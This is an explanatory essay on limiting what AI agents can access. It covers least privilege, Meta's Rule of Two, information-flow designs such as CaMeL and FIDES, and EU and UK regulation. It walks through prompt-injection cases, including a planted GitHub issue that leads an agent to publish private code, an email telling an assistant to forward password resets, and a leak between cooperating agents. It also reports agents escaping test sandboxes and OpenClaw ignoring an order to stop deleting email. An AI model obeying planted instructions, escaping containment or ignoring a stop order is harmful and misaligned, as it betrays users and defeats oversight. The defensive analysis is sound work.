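In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risk to people increases as they give an agent more control. They rank systems from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next, up to an agent that writes and runs its own code without preset limits. They want developers not to build agents at that top level. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other sources.

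Hardly any product is fully autonomous in this sense. Claude Code, for example, writes and runs its own code, but within permission rules. Someone could therefore accept the paper's conclusion and still not know whether an agent should be able to send email. But the paper's reasoning about risk applies at every level of autonomy, so it counts to some degree against each extra permission.

Anthropic's data suggest that tasks with more autonomy often don't carry more risk. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude rated routine checks of computer systems at 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. But people choose what to delegate, and they probably give agents the most freedom where little can go wrong, so the figures don't show that an agent retrieving medical records would be just as safe with more autonomy.

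The most serious reply is that human control is often poor. Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests that requiring a person's approval can protect less well than an automatic reviewer. Unlike the people in the 1980 example, someone clicking through their fiftieth prompt has neither independent information nor a strong reason to use it.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, but thinks people must be able to monitor agents and intervene. That may well be enough when an agent edits a project with saved earlier versions. But a bank transfer or a message to a stranger can go through before anyone notices, so Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger argument there for keeping a person in control before the agent acts.

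## Principles for deciding what an agent may do

People and automatic reviewers both miss some bad actions, and the damage from those actions depends on what the agent can access. Security researchers have therefore proposed principles for deciding in advance what that should be. The best-known principle is decades older than language models.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer programs to check after someone misuses a privilege.

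In one example, an airline booking clerk can make or cancel a reservation for a passenger whose name they can supply, but only boarding staff can print the list of everyone on a flight. So if the police ask the clerk for the list, the request has to go to a manager.

Three more of the eight principles matter a great deal for AI agents:

- Refuse anything that no rule allows. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually stops some work, so people notice it. A mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, and it may go unnoticed for years. Claude Code's rule against "git push", which misses "git -C . push", has this weakness.
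- Check every access. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember an earlier approval, because the person's authority may have changed since. Cowork had this problem when reopened sessions kept their old folder permissions.
- Require two keys for important things, and give them to different people or programs, so that one accident or deception isn't enough.

Least privilege works best when somebody knows in advance what the job requires. An airline can write down what a booking clerk does, but an agent asked to fix a broken program finds out what it needs as it goes, and each discovery may call for different access.

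Saltzer and Schroeder already considered changes to access during use "a severe complication". To find out whether a user called O'Hara could open a file, they explained, one has to check the file's current permissions and also whether O'Hara could change them, or change who may change them. The same checks are needed for agents that can edit their own settings or start other agents. Withdrawing access halfway through a job can ruin the work, but waiting for the job to finish may expose the data.

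### What a narrow token prevents and breaks

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a programming assistant connected to GitHub. The user gives the assistant a token, which GitHub accepts in place of a password. If the token is an older type that covers all repositories (projects' stores of code), the assistant can use about 40 tools on everything the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Its first task is to summarise the open issues (reported problems) in one repository, which takes two read-only tools.

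The extra access matters because anyone can write an issue in a public repository. In one reported attack, a planted instruction led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The table compares the broad token with one that can only read the repository in question.

| What the agent tries to do | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the issues | Works | Works |
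| Obey the planted instruction and publish private code | Works | Fails |
| Fix a failing build (the step that turns code into a working program) | Works | Fails, because it can't write |
| Start on a second repository | Works | Fails, because it can't open it |

The narrow token stops the attack even if neither the model nor the user notices it, but it also blocks the user's next task. Someone who has to create a new token several times a day will soon create a broad one. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Agents don't limit their own access either. In another study they cite, 6 of 11 agents tested in 544 scenarios chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

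One proposal is to lend an agent access for short periods. The agent starts with very little access, and its owner sets an outer limit in advance. Within that limit, the agent can borrow more for a few minutes, such as write access while it repairs a software build. The extra access ends when the loan expires or the agent returns it. This would spare the user most permission prompts, provided the outer limit is well chosen.

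### Permissions computed for each task

Software could also work out the permissions from the user's request. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if three checks agree:

1. The employee's department may use that permission at all.
2. A small language model, having read the description of the task, predicts that the task needs it.
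3. No company rule forbids the resulting combination of permissions.

The test used 600 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100, counting dangerous permissions up to three times as heavily as mild ones. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted access that an agent with every permission would have. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%.

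However, the small model withheld at least one needed permission in 21 of the 100 tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Noyan prompted to make the same predictions, did so in 11%, but it granted unneeded permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings.

The 84.4% figure includes permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The test tasks came from the same invented company as the training tasks, and a real company's requests would probably be messier. An attacker who can influence a task's description can also cause the model to grant too many permissions. A prediction made before work begins can't account for what the agent discovers along the way, which is the main reason least privilege is hard to apply to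 agents.

The rules against combinations added no measurable benefit once the model was working. When Noyan bypassed the model, the rules removed 11.5–13.6% of the access in three departments but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Crude rules about combinations can therefore do more harm than good, but some combinations are dangerous enough to justify a rule.

### Harmless alone, dangerous together

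An assistant can leak private information, such as email, only if it can both read it and send it. A careful person who reviews these two permissions separately might approve both, since neither allows a leak on its own.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Email can supply all three, because the mailbox contains secrets, an attacker can send messages to it, and the assistant can send mail. Willison imagines a message that tells an assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them.

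Willison advised users to avoid the combination entirely. He was not reassured by filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through. He added that a vendor can secure its own product but not the mix of tools a user assembles from several vendors.

Meta turned this idea into a design rule. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

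- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which can comply by giving up any one of the three.

| Property removed | How | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
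|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers | A friend forwards the attacker's message, or loses control of their account |
| B | It works in a test mailbox with nothing private in it | Nearly all of its usefulness | It sends spam |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Quick replies to new people | The person approves without reading |

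Removing C is clearly the best choice for most people, since the assistant can still read and summarise everything.

The two lists differ in their third item, and Meta's version covers sabotage as well as theft. An assistant that can read and delete email but not send it lacks Willison's third ingredient, because it can't send data out, but it still has all three of Meta's properties, because deleting a message changes something.

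Willison wrote in mid-2025 that there was "a very good chance" a model would obey instructions on a web page. That is no longer true of the best models, although a persistent attacker still sometimes succeeds. The combination is now less likely to cause harm on any given day, but it can still do as much damage as before.

Meta's rule also doesn't cover some of the harm that agents have done. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an agent that read the web and filled in a form, and the rule allows that combination (properties A and C). OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email without any attacker involved. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

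Meta's own Muse has all three properties when it sells something on Marketplace, because it reads strangers' messages, uses the seller's account and sends replies. After Matt Robb chose "always allow", the supervision that the rule requires was left to Meta's automatic check, Sentinel.

Parkinson and colleagues build the Rule of Two into their lending scheme, which charges the agent for what it borrows. Reading costs 1 unit a minute, writing 3 and administering 9. The scheme multiplies the total by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three dangerous properties that the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three, the price would be infinite, so the software refuses the loan.

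In the GitHub example, public issues are untrusted input, so reading the repository's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second property and raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent would therefore use far fewer units if it read the code first and got temporary write access only after finding the fault.

The researchers also simulated the GitHub attack. The hijacked agent borrowed access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out, but it could never publish them. The block remains even after the agent gives the access back, because the session records that it touched private data. The drawback is that a user who wants to move private code into a public project needs a special exception.

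All of this comes from a simulation with made-up settings, and nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond to the prices. The researchers accept that prices add no guarantee of their own. A leak takes seconds, so the refusal is the main protection in their example, and the budget only limits how much the agent can read.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

The Rule of Two treats the whole session as tainted once an agent has read a stranger's email. Information-flow control instead tracks each piece of data and limits where it can go and what it can influence. Saltzer and Schroeder called this idea "putting strings on information". They wanted a tax adviser to be able to see a client's income but not pass it to a mailing-list company, and noted that few systems could enforce this.

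CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies the idea to agents. It builds on an earlier suggestion of Willison's to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. On the electricity errand, it would go like this:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: find the supplier's latest bill, extract the amount due, and pay that amount to the supplier's saved account.
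2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the bill. The privileged model never sees it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the bill and returns the amount.
4. The software keeps track of where each value came from.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks a policy, such as a rule that account numbers from emails can't receive payments.

A note in the bill reading "pay this account instead" can't add a step to the program, which existed before any model read the note. The note could still cause the quarantined model to report the wrong amount, so the policy should include a spending cap.

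Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time, which suits tasks that nobody can fully plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain the procedure:

1. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and records who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dee another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both.
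2. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as "email 1".
3. The planner can pass "email 1" to another tool unread, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.
4. If the planner opens the email itself, the software treats its later decisions as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. An untrusted decision can't trigger an important action, and data can't go to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

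Suppose a user asks the assistant to check their email for a meeting request and add the meeting to their calendar. The planner's next step depends on whether there is a request, which depends on untrusted text. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. A "yes" is too short to contain an instruction to send passwords to a stranger, though an attacker could still use it to get a fake meeting into the calendar.

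Labels also miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. If an assistant books a taxi to a hospital only when a private email mentions an appointment, the taxi company can learn something from the booking without seeing the email. Costa and colleagues decided not to block such leaks because that would rule out too many ordinary actions.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES's policy checks on, the benchmark counted three successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and found no real breach. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding the data isn't enough by itself.

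The protection was expensive. This table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed 50% of the tasks and the unprotected agent 84%, on a simple average of the four rows. FIDES still did better than an ordinary agent with added checks, except on travel, where the policies allowed most actions anyway.

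Some of this loss came from the model used, GPT-4o, which often mixed up the names of stored data. With OpenAI's later o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their own design shrank as models improved. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a different system, which enforces limits on delegated authority and asks a simulated person to approve some actions. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo.

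A better model can't recover all of it, however. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is what the policy exists to prevent. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the next step depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which tests a related design on the banking tasks, also found that some kinds of task require weaker defences. Its design makes developers state those exceptions openly. That seems the right way to handle them, because somebody has to decide how far to allow a risky request such as "pay whatever this bill says".

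Information-flow control doesn't ensure that an agent makes sensible decisions. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It picked out a large payment as suspicious without reading the description, then changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced it.

Protections can also fail when agents work together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing almost as many tasks, but that result is for single agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. The main agent correctly treated the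 records as data, but then put the summary into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request, including the summary, as its user's instructions and emailed the outsider.

They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Because the last two figures are so close, the job-applicant case is much better evidence of the weakness than the averages.

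### Credentials of the agent's own

A service has to recognise an agent before it can limit what the agent does. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes that whoever deals with an agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, which user it is acting for, and what that user has permitted it to do.

The user creates a digital authorisation for one agent. The agent presents it to a service, which checks that it is genuine before accepting the request. This can be similar to the way people already give a calendar app access to their account. AP2's mandates do something similar for a single purchase.

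Sharing a password with an agent defeats all three checks, because the service treats the agent's login as the customer's own and has no record of a narrower permission. If something goes wrong, the service's log lists the agent's actions as the customer's, which hinders an investigation and, more seriously, weakens the customer's case for a refund.

Separate credentials are only a first step. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and arrived at a stricter test. People should be able to trace every important action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented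 systems that reliably allow all three. They also list limits on combined permissions among the main unsolved problems, since an agent's credentials could each be traceable and still give it a dangerous combination of permissions.

Traceability also has a drawback for users, because services can more easily refuse an agent that identifies itself. This was part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

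### When an agent has more authority than its user

An agent that has its own credential and uses it only for its proper purpose can still do serious harm on behalf of the wrong person. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate powers for someone who has no right to the result.

Meta's customer support provided a large example in 2026. In March, Meta announced that its AI support assistant would be able to reset passwords and do other important account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. People locked out of Instagram could ask it for a reset link. The system did not check that the email address a person gave belonged to the account, so strangers could take over other people's accounts by requesting reset links for them.

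Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, dates the discovery of the breach to 31 May. A listing by the Maine Attorney General's office dates its start to 17 April and puts the number of people affected at 20,225. That total is an upper limit, because some of the people who reset a password may have been the accounts' real owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* names the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora among the reported victims.

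Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and the fault lay in separate code. That may well be accurate, but the case is still relevant to agents because someone gave the tool power over every account and relied on a check elsewhere that didn't work. The failure didn't require anyone to plant hidden instructions or manipulate the model.

The recovery tool's authority should have depended on who was asking. Reducing its permissions for everyone wouldn't have solved the problem, because it has to be able to reset any customer's password. But a stranger has no right to reset someone else's password, so the tool shouldn't have had permission to do it for one. Ordinary software should enforce this by sending reset links only to an address already on the account, whatever request the model sends.

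The attackers couldn't get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a code or device as well as a password. The code or device serves as Saltzer and Schroeder's second key. Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding links, and promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool. A stricter check will also keep out some real owners, such as people who have lost access to their old email address. They need another way to prove who they are, but 404 Media reports that victims of the takeovers couldn't reach a human.

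### Least autonomy

Least privilege applies to one program or person at a time. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, considers this insufficient for agents because an agent that cannot open a confidential file may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. An agent may also influence other agents that have permissions it lacks.

Suppose one agent files incoming invoices in a shared folder and another pays whatever is in the folder. The first can't spend money, but anyone who tricks it into filing a false invoice may get the second to pay it.

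Parisel's method maps these connections before a company deploys its agents. Two agents are connected if one can write what the other reads, or if they can send each other messages. The method then measures how far apart their permissions are in the organisation. Two resources that share only the company are 1/2 apart, two in the same division are 1/8 apart, and each further shared level divides the distance by four. The distance can double if the resources are sensitive. If it reaches a threshold the company chooses, the connection goes on the map. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it and the agents it can influence are able to do.

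Parisel calls this a generalisation of least privilege but says that it doesn't replace ordinary access control. It is better described as a supplement to access control, because a company still has to decide what each agent may do before it can work out what the agents can do together.

The method is a formal proposal with an illustrative example, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents incidents. It deliberately overestimates an agent's reach, because an agent that can message another can't necessarily control it. It can also underestimate that reach, since the map contains only known connections. For example, a map of OpenAI's hacking tests would probably have missed the package service the agents used to exchange messages.

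"Autonomy" here means combined reach, but the everyday sense of working without supervision also matters. Two agents may have identical access to a bank account, but if one has to wait for a person to approve each transfer, it can do much less harm on its own. A company can therefore reduce autonomy without removing any permission, by requiring approval before one agent's work sets off another's.

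### Models as insiders

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

Companies can require a second signature on large payments without deciding whether an accountant is careless, blackmailed or dishonest. Precautions like this cover all three, and they would also cover an agent's mistakes, prompt injection and bad goals.

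Still, it would be a mistake to treat an agent exactly like a new employee. Noyan observes that many companies already do, by giving each agent a fixed set of credentials for everything its role might require. An employee rarely uses most of that access and would be suspicious if a customer emailed asking them to use it, but an agent might comply. Parkinson and colleagues note that older schemes for rationing access relied on employees' fear of being caught, and that agents don't fear audits. Copies of one model might also all make the same mistake at the same time, unlike a company's accountants.

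Pirch and colleagues instead compare the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer, and the software around it to the operating system, which checks every request regardless of the user's reputation. None of the four agents they tested met that standard. All four put trusted instructions and untrusted data into the same context, the text that the model works from, whereas an operating system keeps different programs' memory separate. The operating-system comparison gives engineers a better idea of which controls to build, though the insider comparison is good for persuading a company that it needs them.

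The principles address different harms, and the evidence for them varies a good deal:

| Principle | Harm it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Damage from any mistake or attack | Later tasks stop for lack of access | Decades of use in computer security; would have stopped the GitHub attack |
| Permissions computed per task | Unused access that a hijacked agent could exploit | 21% of test tasks lacked a permission they needed | One study with 100 invented test tasks |
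| Rule of Two | Prompt injection that steals data or takes serious actions | The agent loses an ability or needs supervision | Worked examples, but no measurements |
| Information-flow control | Untrusted text steering the agent; data reaching the wrong people | Completed tasks fell from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o; probably less with newer models | No successful attacks on FIDES in its test; a demonstrated gap when agents call each other |
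| Separate credentials | Actions that nobody can trace, limit or cancel separately | Services must support them, and can refuse agents more easily | Banks' trouble telling agents from customers; no measured benefit yet |
| Authority that depends on the requester | Agents using their powers for people with no right to them | Some real owners fail the check | The Instagram takeovers |
| Least autonomy | Reach that agents gain through one another | Mapping every connection, including unintended ones | A formal model with an illustrative example |
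| Models as insiders | Mistakes, hijacking and bad goals alike | Second approvals, logs, and staff who can stop a task | An analogy with human staff, untested as a whole |

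## What regulators require and allow

Companies can ignore principles such as least privilege unless a law or a customer requires otherwise. The law has not simply moved from restricting AI systems' access to granting it. European law made banks open payment accounts to outside services years before Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and China restricted an AI agent in its state bodies three years after the block.

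A regulator can forbid an AI system's access to networks, personal files or money, set conditions on that access, decide who pays when it causes harm, or require someone else to allow it.

| Kind | Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding access | Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI |
| Forbidding access | China's limits on OpenClaw, 2026 | State bodies and state-run companies that received them |
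| Setting conditions | EU and UK data-protection law | Organisations that handle personal data |
| Setting conditions | AI Act rules on human oversight | Makers and users of "high-risk" systems, from December 2027 |
| Setting conditions | AI Act rules on general-purpose models | Model developers, with extra duties for the most powerful models |
| Setting conditions, as advice | Singapore's framework, the UK regulator's report and NIST's work | Nobody |
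| Assigning liability | EU Product Liability Directive; US rules on bank transfers | Manufacturers; banks and their customers |
| Obliging others to permit access | EU and UK payment rules | Banks |

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Eleven days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data and opened an investigation, as AGI's *“Raccolta illecita di dati”, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

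In April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of demands by 30 April (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to training on it, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same matter, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

The Garante's order restricted Italians' access to ChatGPT but contained nothing about an agent's permissions, such as access to people's accounts. ChatGPT's first plugins had appeared only a week earlier, for a small group, so for most Italian users the program could still only write text.

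Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) bases the order on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets any EU data-protection authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. This power matters more for agents than the order itself, because an authority could also use it to stop a company's agent from reading mailboxes. The Garante used its powers again in January 2025, against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

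### Data protection in the EU and the UK

The GDPR doesn't mention AI agents, but it applies to any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Two of its principles resemble least privilege. An organisation may collect data only for specified purposes, and may process only the data necessary for those purposes. It must also build these limits into its default settings. A company whose assistant reads an entire mailbox to find one electricity bill would therefore need a good reason not to limit the search to the supplier's messages.

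The law exempts people's purely personal activities, so someone who lets an assistant read a friend's messages doesn't normally break it, but the company that runs the assistant can't rely on that exemption. The friend can ask the company what data it holds about them and object to some uses. These rights protect other people more than any setting in the product does, but the friend may never learn that an agent was involved.

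The GDPR also limits decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. This could cover a lender's agent that refuses loans, but not a shopper's agent that chooses shoes. European regulators' guidance requires the human role in such decisions to be more than a token gesture, performed by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Someone who approves prompts out of habit might not meet that standard.

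Britain has since loosened its version of this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some restrictions on automated decisions, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*. The change gives organisations more freedom to make decisions by software, but it doesn't give agents access to anything.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents in January 2026, presenting its views as "early thoughts". The report describes four possible futures, which differ in how capable agents become and how widely organisations adopt them. Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI* quotes an ICO director as saying that personal agents "could be paying for goods, booking flights and helping with household finances". The ICO treats this as something to prepare for and does not propose a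 ban.

In its report on agentic AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raises concerns about security, agents that process more personal data than they need, and uncertainty over which company in a supply chain is responsible. According to Turner, the ICO warns that organisations adopting agents share responsibility with the developers. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out that the report isn't formal guidance. It is therefore not binding, though organisations must still comply with the data-protection law it discusses.

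### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the EU AI Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents. The Act has no separate category for them. An agent maker's obligations depend mainly on how the agent is used and on the model inside it.

The law places no specific duties on many uses of AI. When the European Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group, according to its answers to common questions. The estimate predates today's agents, but an assistant that sorts its owner's email would probably still belong there.

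Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required interactive AI systems, including agents that deal with other people, to tell people that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). If Matt Robb had lived in Paris instead of Toronto, the buyer of his keyboard should probably have been told that a program wrote "Yep, I'm here!"

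Stricter rules apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. A recruiter's agent that scores CVs would usually be high-risk, even if it runs on the same model as a harmless email assistant. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight, the maker must design a high-risk system so that the people in charge of it can:

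- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar, in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a company could let an agent work alone while someone monitors it. The one exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article also has no rule on which files, sites or accounts an agent may reach.

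The stop requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably demands more than a way to send a stop command. When Summer Yue messaged OpenClaw to stop deleting email, it carried on. A high-risk system with that fault would have trouble complying.

None of these requirements is binding yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The delay, perhaps the clearest recent case of EU lawmakers easing a restriction, gives companies more time to use agents in sensitive work before the requirements apply.

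The duties on general-purpose models are already in force. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. Giving a model more tools can therefore bring its developer more duties, but the law lets the developer choose most of the safeguards.

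### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and test models itself. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, says in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* that the office can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, limit a model's availability in Europe.

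The AI Office's first difficult case involved the agents that left their test environments in July. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Without naming any company, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first round of requests to leading developers covered outside testing, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

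On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, and that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. The Commission has confirmed much less. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

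The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't cover their tests, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) examines this exemption and its limits. For example, the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions".

The EU's AI Act exempts laboratory testing but not real-world testing, which it defines as testing done outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to stay inside the laboratory, so on a literal reading, an accidental escape might remain exempt even if the AI system hacked a real company. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, says more broadly in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, and that its main concepts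 concern putting products on the market.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about the escape in May, which suggests that testing incidents are not always exempt.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers models that no customer can use. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had the broadest role in the attack on Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover such models. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, considers purely internal models generally outside the Act's scope, but only if they aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect individuals' rights. The second condition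 looks hard to meet for a model that breaks into a company and copies its users' data.

The Commission has the better argument about the law's purpose. A duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model would achieve little if it began only once the model was on sale, because developers test the most dangerous abilities before then. But courts also have to follow the law's text, which explicitly exempts testing. The Commission's case would be easier to make if the model were already on the market, or if the case focused on the adequacy of the developer's risk assessment instead of the test itself.

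Reporting duties are also uncertain. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that similar incidents in future might not require a report.

Even a successful case might not change an agent's permissions. Restricting sales of a released model would not fix a laboratory's sandbox. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could claim to have fixed the problem or switched models. Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until a safety problem is solved. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted such limits before any regulator ordered them to.

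### Liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not regulate what an AI agent may access.

If a defective agent deletes someone's family photographs, they can claim for the lost data under the directive, but they probably can't claim if it pays the wrong electricity company, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't use it.

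Manufacturers also have defences. Gori notes that they can argue that a product left their control against their will. If an agent escapes from a sandbox, it is unclear whether this defence requires only that the developer did not want the escape, or whether a court should ask what the developer did to prevent it.

### Advice from Singapore and NIST

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI gives the most direct official advice on what agents should be able to access. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, calling it the first comprehensive guide of its kind (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)), and updated it on 20 May (Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*).

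Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) sets out its four parts. In practice, they recommend that a company:

1. choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's autonomy, tools and data before it starts
2. make particular people accountable, and decide at which important points someone must approve an action
3. test the agent, and restrict it to approved services
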